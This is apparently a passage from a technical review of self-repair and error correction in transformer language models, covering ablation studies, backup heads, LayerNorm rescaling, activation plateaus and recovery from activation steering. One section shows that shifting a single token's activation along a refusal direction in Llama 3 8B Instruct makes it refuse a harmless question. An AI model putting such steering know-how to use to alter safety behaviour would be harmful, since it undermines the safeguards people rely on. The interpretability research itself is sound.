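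Because repair is incomplete, ablation can still help researchers identify which heads matter. A few heads are so much more important than the rest that they tend to stand out even if repair hides half of their effect. Borderline heads are harder to classify, because a researcher could wrongly include or exclude one depending on how much later components compensate for its loss.

### Measurements on newer models

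More recent work has found compensation in models newer than GPT-2 and Pythia, though it has mostly measured something slightly different.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers write to the residual stream when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity between neighboring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2 and sometimes reached −0.4. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

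To test whether the second layer was responding to the first, Patrawala and colleagues rescaled the first layer's contribution before the second layer read it. The second layer's opposition grew roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the similarity became positive in some places, most strongly in the earlier layers, meaning the second layer was now writing some of what the first would have written. This resembles self-repair one layer after the damage. But Patrawala and colleagues caution that removing a whole layer's output puts the model in a state that does not occur in normal use, and that the boost may have a different cause from the ordinary correction. They also compared the directions of vectors, which does not measure how much of the next token's score was recovered.

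Only two model families, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, showed no systematic correction between neighbors. GPT-2 small has the best-documented backup heads of any model, so self-repair evidently does not require this kind of correction. Phi may be less of an exception than it seemed, since *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports that Phi-3-mini does show the cancellation once one accounts for a component that each layer's outputs have in common.

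*Every Ablation Is a Dose* measured compensation in chat versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion weights. The models had to judge whether a statement was true or false, and in each model one or two neurons had an unusually large effect on the answer. The researchers gave these neurons the values they would have had for a matching statement with the opposite answer, then measured how 81 later units, such as single neurons, responded. They chose only units that the change could reach. Of these, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the change. These proportions are weak evidence about the models as a whole, because the researchers had chosen units connected with words for truth and falsehood.

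Changing just those one or two neurons removed between 53% and 57% of the models' preference for the right verdict, even after all later components had responded. Chinchilla lost much less when McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in a middle layer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because giving a neuron the opposite value adds evidence for the wrong answer as well as removing evidence for the right one. But they show that widespread compensation does not guarantee that a behavior will survive.

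*Conditional Co-Ablation* provides broader, if less direct, evidence. In 11 of 12 cases outside the original task, covering four kinds of mechanism, the growth in a head's importance after the researchers removed others went together with repair that they measured by intervening on the model. They also used the method to fill gaps in incomplete accounts of which heads perform a task. In all eight models they tried outside the GPT-2 family, the heads it selected filled those gaps better than the same number of randomly chosen heads.

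Compensation can also run out. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, from Pythia-410M one after another. The backup response grew as the damage accumulated. The heads that normally lower a copied token's score did so less and less, and had almost stopped by the tenth removal. This weakening helps compensate for the lost heads, but only until there is no suppression left to reduce. In both Pythia-410M and the other models tested, the measured repair did not match the removed contribution.

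Damage to early layers may be especially hard to repair. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Later layers showed clear self-repair when a middle or late layer was skipped, but they did not recover when an early layer was skipped. Ablating early layers in Chinchilla also had large total effects, but the direct effects of those layers were close to zero, so that experiment could not have shown much repair of early layers even if it occurred.

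The amount of self-repair can also change with training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) followed one of the three name-mover heads from the IOI task while training the model further on that task. Self-repair for this head rose steadily at first and then shifted abruptly. The rise does not necessarily mean that practicing a behavior makes it more robust, because the training also strengthened the heads involved, and a stronger head leaves a larger loss to repair. If later components always make up 60% of a loss, doubling a head's direct effect from 0.5 to 1.0 also doubles the self-repair from 0.3 to 0.6, without making the network any better at compensating.

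### One forward pass and one token

Almost all of these results concern a single forward pass, the computation that turns a text into scores for the next token. Wang, McGrath, Rushing and their colleagues supplied the text themselves and examined one score or compared two. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reads each verdict from a single position and leaves open what happens when a model generates text.

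Behavior over many steps could be more fragile than these scores suggest. An agent that needs 1,000 steps to finish a task, with a 0.1% chance of an irrecoverable error at each step, succeeds about 37% of the time. If an ablation raises the chance of error to 0.3% even after self-repair, the agent succeeds only about 5% of the time, although its next-token scores would be nearly unchanged. Behavior could also be more robust than the scores suggest, because a model that generates text reads what it has already written and may correct an early mistake. A single forward pass cannot show this kind of recovery.

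How well later layers can compensate also depends on where the damage occurs. McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer only at the last token of the prompt, so later layers could still use the intact vectors at earlier tokens. Pruning a layer removes its contribution at every token, including those from which a compensating layer would have retrieved the answer. Noise and rounding disturb every component, including the ones that would compensate.

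A disposition such as refusing harmful requests probably also depends on more than the components that write the final answer, because some part of the network has to detect that a request is harmful before later parts can act on it. Most measurements of self-repair so far concern the last steps, where a component adds directly to a token's score. Rushing and Nanda call this a strong limitation of their work and say it is unclear whether the mechanisms they found also operate for components that affect the output indirectly.

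## What produces the compensation

Self-repair is the gap between two measurements, so anything that changes the output after an ablation can contribute to it, even if it doesn't do the ablated component's job. Researchers have proposed several sources: the rescaling at the end of the network, neurons and attention heads that suppress the answer, and backup heads that take over a task. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether these backup heads really take over.

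### Rescaling by LayerNorm

Before a transformer converts the residual stream vector into logits, it divides the vector by a scaling factor S proportional to the vector's length. This step is called LayerNorm. Some models, including Llama, use a variant, RMSNorm, which has the same effect here. If an ablation makes the vector shorter, the model divides by a smaller number, S′, which scales up every logit by a factor of S/S′.

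Rushing and Nanda worked out what follows for a head in the last layer, when no later head or MLP can respond:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 15, that ablating the head takes away 0.5, and that S/S′ is 1.02. Then the change is

0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. A 2% change in scale matters this much because it applies to the whole logit, which is usually far larger than one head's direct effect.

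The vector tends to get shorter because components that favor the same token write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the total, and a replacement taken from unrelated text is unlikely to lengthen it again. Rushing and Nanda illustrated this with a last-layer head in Pythia-160M that shows the effect well, using the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. Replacing the head's output with its output on other text put S/S′ above 1 for 91% of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output did so for 99%, and replacing it with zero did so for all of them. With another last-layer head, substituting zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

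However, LayerNorm's rescaling cannot save a behavior that depends on which token ranks first. It multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it can restore some of the model's confidence in an answer that is still ahead after the ablation, but it cannot put an answer back in the lead. Suppose that a rival token in the example has a logit of 14.8 and the head does not affect it. Without rescaling, the rival would lead by 14.8 to 14.5 after the ablation. With rescaling, it leads by 15.10 to 14.79.

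### Neurons and heads that push against the answer

In Chinchilla, much of the compensation came from late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's score and lowered it less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and traced it to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP and examined the tokens where that MLP compensated most. The neuron responsible for most of the repair had usually been lowering the correct token's score, and it did so less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole nearly always raised that score, so a layer can favor an answer overall even when the repair comes from the few neurons in it that oppose that answer.

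A few neurons can produce much of the compensation. The last MLP in Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons, and after Rushing and Nanda ablated one late head, a single neuron made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But which neurons matter depends on the text. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens. Roughly 40% of the neurons in the final layer also changed slightly, and these changes partly canceled out, so anti-erasure by a few neurons is only part of the layer's response.

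Attention heads can counteract earlier layers in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies a head in GPT-2 small that lowers a token's score if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This rule explains 76.9% of the head's effect. The head is one of the two negative name movers from the IOI task, and it lowers the score of the name that the name movers copy toward the output. When the name movers are ablated, the head has little to suppress, so it lowers that score less and partly makes up for their loss.

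McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to copy suppression. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the same research, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that the other negative name mover also suppresses copying, but less strongly. They conclude that copy suppression explains some but not all of the self-repair in indirect object identification (IOI).

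### Backups that an intact network cannot reveal

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, focuses on the backup heads, which it treats as dormant components that tests on the intact model may miss. For example, a primary component might normally output 1, while its backup outputs nothing as long as the primary's output is above 0.5 but outputs 1 if it falls to zero. In the intact model, the backup outputs nothing, and neither slightly changing its input nor removing it has any effect. The same is true of a component that never does anything. The paper proves that no score based only on such measurements, taken one component at a time in the intact model, can always distinguish the two.

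The proposed method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures every candidate twice:

score = (effect of removing the candidate after the primary components are gone) − (effect of removing it from the intact model)

The effect is a squared change in the model's output, with more weight on tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability, so measuring it doesn't require knowing the right answer. In IOI, the three name movers are the primary components and the other 141 heads are candidates. A candidate could interact with one, two or all three name movers, which makes seven possible combinations. The change in the candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all seven interactions, so the method captures them together without testing each one.

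The combined removals described earlier are strong evidence that something in IOI compensates. The new score, which compares the intact and damaged models, also identified the backups well, ranking a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time (an AUC of 0.941). The best method using only the intact model reached an AUC of 0.665, and the best using only the damaged model reached 0.767.

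An AUC of 0.941 still allows many false positives when only 8 of 141 candidates are backups. Average precision, which drops when non-backup heads rank near the top, was only 0.557, though the best intact-model method reached just 0.098.

These backups together already contributed 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model, so "dormant" is also too strong a word for them. Their contribution rose gradually as the researchers removed more of the name movers, reaching 1.68 with all of them gone. The toy backup, by contrast, would contribute nothing until its input crossed a threshold.

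### Compensation as a standing opposition

*Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, argues that the later component was already opposing the ablated one, and that ablation releases this opposition rather than switching anything on. Deleting a component can't show which explanation is right, because it gives only one damaged state to compare with the intact one. The researchers therefore varied the signal by degrees.

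The models judged statements that came in pairs, one true and one false. Suppose a key neuron has an activation of 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement the model is reading. The dose is +1 when the neuron has its normal value for the statement being read, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when it has its value for the other statement.

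This scale shows how misleading an ordinary ablation can be. Setting the neuron to 0 is meant to give both statements a dose of 0, but it gives the true statement a dose of −2, which reverses the signal at double strength, and the false statement a dose of +2, which doubles the normal signal.

The researchers then measured a later unit's contribution, E, to the model's preference for the right verdict. E is the part of that preference that disappears when the unit takes the value it would have had for the other statement. They found that E changed with the dose roughly along a straight line:

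E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the key neurons carry no signal, and γ (gamma) is how strongly the unit responds to them. The paper calls a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. For one counterweight in the last layer of Mistral, own is about −0.39 and γ about −0.40:

- Intact model (dose +1): −0.39 − 0.40 = −0.79
- Signal removed (dose 0): −0.39
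- Signal reversed (dose −1): −0.39 + 0.40 = +0.01

Removing the signal therefore improves this neuron's contribution by 0.40. This would count as self-repair, even though the neuron still pushes the model away from the correct verdict.

Of the 81 later units that the key neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted to the responses at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at +½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of a unit's range, and explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Curves through the same three points predicted the responses more accurately, so the linear law is an approximation to a smooth response. These results would be hard to reconcile with an abrupt switch.

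Two other findings suggest that the opposition exists before any ablation. The size of γ correlated with how closely a unit's input weights matched the direction in which the key neurons write (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The same main counterweights also responded in versions of the models without chat training, so chat training didn't create the compensation. In Gemma, Qwen and Mistral, these units restored only 11% to 27% of the lost preference before chat training and 6% to 11% after it.

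The law has a limited range. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off, and only ten of the 68 units stay on their lines. The evidence also comes from a single task and the narrow set of units mentioned earlier.

A smaller test on IOI in GPT-2 small partly addresses this concern. The researchers replaced the outputs of two name movers with their outputs on a sentence with the names exchanged, then measured ten later heads that the swap could reach. Seven followed the law, all with a negative γ, including five of the seven backups among the ten. The copy-suppression head had the most negative γ, at −0.89, compared with −0.13 for the next. Of the other three heads, two barely responded, and the third had a curved response that became nearly straight once the researchers also controlled the copy-suppression head.

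The count of seven heads with reliable slopes depends somewhat on the analysis. Two of the seven no longer had reliable slopes when the researchers left out the intact model's data. In a separate run with another way of choosing the reference value, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

### Where the accounts conflict, and where both can hold

The two papers disagree about whether an ablation recruits a new component or releases an existing relationship. The gradual responses favor release, and this includes the gradual rise of the backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. But a negative γ doesn't show that a component is unable to take over. That depends on "own", its contribution once the original signal is gone. Two invented units, both with a γ of −0.5, show the difference:

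| | Intact (dose +1) | Signal removed (dose 0) | Signal reversed (dose −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure opposition, own = 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Restrained backup, own = +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

The restrained backup contributes nothing in the intact model but supports the right answer once the signal is gone. It therefore fits the description of a dormant backup, and it also follows the dose law exactly.

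A unit that only opposes the key neurons also ends up supporting the right answer, but only at dose −1, when their signal is reversed and they favor the wrong answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports neurons that go from opposing the right answer to strongly supporting it, and most of that support appears when the signal is reversed. The support is therefore poor evidence that these neurons could produce the right answer on their own.

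Restrained backups seem to be rare among the units tested, judging by the paper's fitted values. Of the 52 counterweights, 33 still oppose the right verdict at dose 0. The other 19 have an "own" of zero or more, but only three exceed 0.02. One of the three, a neuron in Mistral, is almost exactly a restrained backup, contributing 0.002 in the intact model and 0.095 with the signal removed. The other two already supported the right verdict in the intact model.

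The IOI backups seem to differ because, as a group, they support the right name in the intact model and support it more after the name movers are removed, so they cannot merely be ceasing to oppose it. It seems more likely that the name movers suppress them. The weights are consistent with this: in IOI, the size of γ correlated with the weights that determine where a later head attends (0.82) and had no clear relation to those that determine what it copies. *All's Fair in Love and Love* also describes links in the weights through which name movers increase or decrease how much later heads attend to names.

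One paper proves that certain scores can miss a backup in the intact model, while the other predicts γ from the model's weights. These findings are compatible because the proof covers measurements of one component at a time, and the prediction uses the connection between two. The weights predict only the approximate size of γ. They don't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, or whether its "own" is positive, so researchers still have to intervene to find out.

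### How much of the repair comes from LayerNorm

The published estimates of LayerNorm's share range from about 30% to less than 5%, but they measure different things:

| Source | Intervention | What LayerNorm's part is compared with | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | One head's output replaced with its output on other text | The head's direct effect | About 30% |
| *Conditional Co-Ablation* | Three name movers removed | The growth in the known backups' effects | About 20% |
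| *Every Ablation Is a Dose* | One or two neurons moved toward or past their value for the opposite statement | The change in the contributions of three selected neurons | At most 4.5% |

LayerNorm's share can vary widely depending on what it is compared with. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5, self-repair restores 0.3, and LayerNorm accounts for 0.15 of that, then LayerNorm's share is 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda calculated their figure as a share of the direct effect, though they also describe it as a share of the self-repair. They capped the percentage for each token, and warn that the result could partly mean that LayerNorm restores more than the head's whole direct effect in 30% of cases.

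The 20% figure comes from a run in which the researchers held the scaling factors at their intact values. The known backups kept about 80% of their growth, and the AUC for finding them rose from 0.941 to 0.983. LayerNorm therefore cannot be the source of the backup signal. The growth is also measured in squared units, which exaggerate the effect of a change in scale compared with the change in the logits.

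*Every Ablation Is a Dose* gave the key neurons values that favored the opposite verdict. This adds a new signal to the residual stream as well as removing the old one, so the stream's vector need not get shorter. The paper says its estimate does not carry over to deletions. The low estimate therefore does not refute the high one, since LayerNorm may well matter when a component is deleted and hardly at all when its signal is swapped. Within the normal range of activations, LayerNorm's share was at most 0.6%, and the 4.5% figure came from the most extreme dose. Rescaling also can't explain why a neuron goes from opposing an answer to supporting it, because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign.

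### What the difference means for a damaged network

A spare copy can replace a lost function, but a counterweight that stops suppressing an answer can restore only the amount it was suppressing. This difference matters even when the damage is slight. Suppose a main component contributes 2.0 to an answer and rounding reduces that contribution by 10%, to 1.8.

Damage that cuts the main component's contribution from 2.0 to 1.8 is a 10% loss. If a counterweight always subtracts 70% of that contribution, the pair's total falls from 0.60 to 0.54, which is also a 10% loss, so the counterweight provides no relative protection. If a backup instead makes up 70% of any shortfall, the total falls from 2.0 to 1.94, a 3% loss. Both arrangements would get the same self-repair score because the total falls by 0.06 in each, compared with 0.20 for the main component alone.

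Losing a silent backup changes nothing until the main component fails too, but losing the counterweight more than triples the pair's contribution, from 0.6 to 2.0. That increase could make the model overconfident or bring out a response it normally suppresses.

There is good evidence that the IOI backups really replace what was removed, but only in one small model and on one narrow task. In the true-or-false task, most of the compensation seems to come from weaker opposition by other components.

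### Why training would produce compensation

Ordinary training doesn't ablate components, so it doesn't reward the network for compensating for their loss. Rushing and Nanda point out that an ablation may create internal states that no input could produce. They had first assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but LayerNorm's contribution turned out to be a side effect of its mathematics. Other forms of compensation may also be by-products of something useful in the intact network.

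Calibration is one such use. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Suppose that several heads copy a name and together push its probability to 95%, although it is right only 80% of the time. The average training loss is then

−0.8 × ln 0.95 − 0.2 × ln 0.05 ≈ 0.64

A later component that reduces the probability to 80% lowers the loss to 0.50, so training would favor such a component even if no other component ever failed. This fits McDougall and colleagues' finding that copy suppression improves GPT-2 small's calibration. A late head is well suited to making this correction because it can respond to the combined prediction of all the earlier heads.

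Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It proposes that each layer treats the residual stream as a guess at the next token and tries to reduce the error. As a simplified example, suppose that a layer moves the score of a token 70% of the way toward a target of 3. If the current score is g, the layer adds

0.7 × (3 − g) = 2.1 − 0.7g

When g is 4, the layer subtracts 0.7, leaving 3.3. If an ablation removes 2 points of earlier support, g falls to 2 and the layer adds 0.7, giving 2.7. The layer has switched from reducing support for the token to increasing it, and its contribution falls linearly as g rises, as in the dose law. A network that refines its predictions in this way could contain both counterweights and backups without a separate repair mechanism.

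Some heads behave as the hypothesis predicts. When Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its own input, some heads contributed less. In one head of GPT-2 Medium, the reduction was proportional to the amount added. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighboring layers often correct each other. They cite earlier work in which transformers tolerated having layers swapped, which makes sense if nearby layers do similar work.

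But other heads contributed more when they received their own output. Previous-token and induction heads don't seem to benefit from repair, and some tasks need several heads to act in a particular order. Rushing and Nanda therefore present the hypothesis as speculative. Even where it holds, a later layer can only correct errors that are detectable from the information still available.

Superposition, in which features overlap, might contribute too. Activating one feature can wrongly activate another, and training might develop components that cancel this interference. Ablating the source of the interference would leave these components with nothing to cancel, which would look like self-repair. If this conjecture is right, compensation should be stronger in networks that are narrow for the number of features they represent.

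Backups may also develop because components fail often enough in training for a backup to lower the loss. Dropout causes such failures deliberately, but even without it, a head may fail to respond in some texts where a later head could do its job. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repairs itself, so dropout is not necessary. It could still make compensation depend more on real replacement and less on later components reducing their erasure. GPT-2 small, which has the best-documented backups, was trained with dropout, while the most regular compensation in Chinchilla came almost entirely from reduced erasure. But the models also differ in size and the experiments in task, so this comparison is only suggestive. A proper test would train two models that differ only in dropout and compare the amount and type of compensation in each.

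## How disturbed activations return to normal

A disturbance can also change the signal inside a network while leaving every component in place. Experimenters do this by changing an activation, here the whole residual stream vector at one token, and letting the remaining layers run as usual. Small changes often shrink before they reach the output because later layers pull similar states together. A language model can also recover over a longer stretch of text, by abandoning an answer that has gone off topic and starting again.

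### Plateaus around natural activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated activations near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions while keeping their length constant. When an activation came from ordinary text, the model's predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which displaces a vector by roughly two thirds of its length. Randomly drawn vectors did not show this tolerance. Researchers use the term "activation plateau" for the region around a natural activation where predictions barely change.

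Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked at what lies between two natural activations. They took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". After the first layer, they replaced the first prompt's activation A with a blend of A and the second prompt's activation B:

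A + α(B − A)

As α rose from 0 to 1, the output stayed close to that of the first prompt, then jumped and stayed close to that of the second. Janiak and colleagues repeated this with 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The jump was steeper in larger models and after more training. In untrained models the output changed almost evenly, so training creates the plateaus. Gemma models were an exception, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B by rotating activations instead of blending them.

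*Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that plateaus in GPT-2 Large build up gradually, with each further layer flattening them and sharpening the boundary between them. Holding the outputs of the attention blocks constant while the activation changed made little difference, but holding the outputs of the MLPs constant eliminated the plateaus. A version of the model without LayerNorm had almost the same plateaus, so they do not depend on the rescaling that contributes to self-repair.

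A one-dimensional example shows how many weak corrections add up. Suppose that 0 and 1 are two natural states and that each layer moves a state x between them to 3x² − 2x³. This rule compresses differences near 0 and near 1, and stretches them around 0.5:

| Starting state | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
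| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The state at 0.20 returns almost completely within three layers. The states at 0.45 and 0.55 start close together but finish at opposite ends, although no single layer moves either of them far.

### Why superposition calls for error correction

Superposition is one reason training might produce layers that shrink errors. When a layer computes with overlapping features, they interfere with each other, and the resulting errors pass to the next layer. If every layer tripled an error of 0.01, the error would reach 0.81 after four layers, making a feature that is on (1) indistinguishable from one that is off (0).

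*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a network can keep errors from accumulating by alternating layers that compute with layers that correct. A correcting layer takes on-off features stored in superposition and returns the same features with much less interference. This doubles the number of layers, but it lets a network of width d compute with roughly d^1.5 features at every step. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) also identifies accumulating error as the reason an earlier construction was limited to a single layer.

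In the proof, the correcting layer works only if the interference is already small, and the whole construction may fail on a negligible fraction of inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) points out that reliability on average does not imply robustness against an adversary, since the averages assume that nobody chose the inputs to target the network's particular features. A network could therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail under a much smaller, deliberately designed disturbance.

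It is less certain whether real models correct errors for this reason. Hänni and colleagues call the plateaus in GPT-2 weak evidence. Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge in their post that GPT-2 may simply behave oddly on unfamiliar activations, and a commenter argued that similar results should appear even without superposition.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested a more specific prediction. A network that corrects interference should respond more readily to a real feature than to an arbitrary mixture of features. They estimated feature directions from contrasting prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and pushed activations along two of these directions at once. They modeled the response as depending on

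w₁|a₁|^p + w₂|a₂|^p

where a₁ and a₂ are the sizes of the push in each direction, and w₁ and w₂ are the model's sensitivities to them. If p is 2, mixtures have no disadvantage once one allows for the two sensitivities. If p is larger, a mixture needs a bigger push to have the same effect.

The median p was 2.30 for the contrast directions and about 2.0 for random directions and other controls. The contrast directions gave values above 2 in all six models tested, which had between 1.7 and 9 billion weights. The difference is consistent but small. If two directions are equally sensitive, an even mixture of them has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a push in one direction to have the same effect, which is about 5% larger at p = 2.3.

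The true effect may be bigger, because the estimated directions probably only approximate the model's own features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the researchers deliberately misaligned the directions. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus could also arise if layers return any unusual activation to the normal range, without treating individual features differently.

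### Basins in activation space

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, describe activation space as a cluster of basins, regions into which the layers draw nearby activations. (The weights stay fixed here, whereas a loss basin is a region of possible weights.) They explored this space with a circular probe. Starting from an activation x and a direction u at right angles to it, they computed the points

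length of x × (cos θ × direction of x + sin θ × u)

for all angles θ. These points form a circle around the origin, so they all have the same length as x. The researchers sent them through one or more layers and took two measurements. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Speed is how far the output moves for a small step around the circle. Low speed means that the layers compress differences, and high speed means that they stretch them.

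Finlayson and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. In many experiments, they removed all context except a start-of-text marker so that the results would mainly reflect the MLPs.

Researchers compared natural activations with three kinds of synthetic ones. Norm-matched activations had realistic lengths but random directions. They made shuffled activations by exchanging each coordinate's values among natural activations, which preserved that coordinate's average and spread. Gaussian activations also preserved how the coordinates vary together.

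Natural activations lay in a region where the norm grew modestly, surrounded by areas where it grew much more. Gaussian and shuffled activations fell in the same region, but many layers reduced their norm, while the norm of natural activations usually grows from layer to layer. At each model's best layer, norm growth alone distinguished natural from Gaussian activations with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997 (0.5 is chance). At some other layers, particularly the last ones, it did little better than chance.

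Synthetic activations grew more normally as they passed through more layers. Finlayson and colleagues take this as a sign that the model moves them toward regions where natural activations lie. This evidence is indirect because an activation can grow at a normal rate without recovering any particular content.

The clearest difference appeared on circles drawn through two activations. Between two natural activations, the speed rose to a peak, which the researchers call a barrier, whereas two synthetic activations generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996. The layers therefore seem to keep natural activations apart as well as correct small deviations from them. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) had found a similar difference, with activations assembled from sparse autoencoder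 features lacking the plateaus of real ones. Building an activation from realistic features therefore does not guarantee that a network will respond to it as it would to a natural one.

### Moving an activation into another basin

Basins may explain when steering, or adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior, works. On this account, the vector takes effect only if it pushes the activations across a barrier and out of their current basin. Otherwise, the push fades.

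Finlayson and colleagues illustrated this with refusal in Llama 3 8B Instruct. They computed a refusal direction from the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. Along this direction, many tokens had two basins. The model's activations lay in the compliance basin when it answered "Why is the sky blue?" and in the refusal basin when it refused to explain how to poison someone.

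The researchers then asked the model about the sky again and moved the activation of only the first response token into the refusal basin, whereas steering methods usually push every token by a smaller amount. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens also tended to lie in the refusal basin, although the researchers had not moved them. This is one illustrative example, and it doesn't show what sustained the refusal. The model also reads the words it has already written and continues from them. The later tokens might therefore have landed in the basin because the response began as a refusal, even if the basin's geometry had no effect.

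In Llama 3.1 8B, English and Chinese text occupied separate basins, which allowed a quantitative test of steering between languages. If steering works by moving activations across the barrier, it should work best when each activation lands at the bottom of the target basin. Finlayson and colleagues compared pushing each activation to that point with a fixed push whose strength they had tuned on Wikipedia text. On other text, aiming for the bottom of the basin raised the share of next tokens in Chinese script from 74.8% to 77.9%, while the best possible strength for each token would have given 82.4%. On Wikipedia, the gain was only one percentage point. The basins thus help predict how far to push, but the fixed push achieved most of the effect without them.

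### Recovery while the model writes

All these corrections happen within one forward pass. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied recovery over a whole response, while the disturbance continued at every token. They asked models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them toward an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature. They set the steering strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

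In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability while being steered toward the topic of body positions. It first wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The steering still affected the second attempt, which included an out-of-place reference to a law of optics.

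Another language model divided each response into attempts and scored them. It counted a new attempt only where the text openly started over, so the results exclude gradual recovery. These are the shares of responses that restarted, and that restarted and ended with a better attempt than the first:

| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| No steering (all models) | 0% | 0% |
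| Llama-3.3-70B, steered | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| The same, with 26 features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, steered with directions from Wikipedia articles | 5.4% | 3.6% |

Four smaller models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families improved after a restart less than 1% of the time. The cause could be size, design or training. None of the five models tested was trained specifically for step-by-step reasoning. Such training often leads models to correct themselves openly even without steering, so the rates could be quite different in reasoning models.

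McKenzie and colleagues found the 26 features by comparing matched pairs of questions and answers with shuffled pairs. Removing the features lowered the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. Removing random features that were active about as often and as strongly did not reduce successful recovery, which was 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, removing the original features reduced successful recovery by 30% to 45%. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but most of it remains without them. About half of them were more active when the text was on topic, so they are a mixed group.

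Two further controls test the restart separately from what follows it. In the first, the researchers gave an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic response and let it continue. It restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time and nearly always improved when it did. On the same prompts, the steered model restarted 2% to 3% of the time and improved in about half of those cases. Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even if the model doesn't detect the steering itself.

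The other control tested whether a steered model stays on topic after a restart because of the new on-topic text. Continuations scored 8.7 with no preceding text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage of matching length, while the model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent context thus accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest the rest could come from the correction's specific wording or from internal mechanisms. Selection may also contribute, because they count only restarts that led to a better answer as recoveries.

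Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the task if it went off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but they were no more likely to succeed, so a model can evidently learn the wording of self-correction without getting better at recovering.

### When the correction holds the wrong state

Both kinds of recovery work only against limited disturbances. In the one-dimensional example, the rule that returns 0.45 to 0 also moves 0.55 to 1. Likewise, once an activation has crossed a barrier, the layers that would have corrected a smaller push help keep it in the new basin. In the steering experiments, restarts were most common when the push was slightly weaker than the calibrated strength, and stronger pushes made the output repetitive.

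Text can also keep a model in a wrong state. On-topic text helps keep a steered model on topic, so off-topic text presumably helps keep it off topic. Even after the researchers stopped steering, the model openly restarted in at most 13.5% of cases, though it may sometimes have drifted back to the topic without an open restart.

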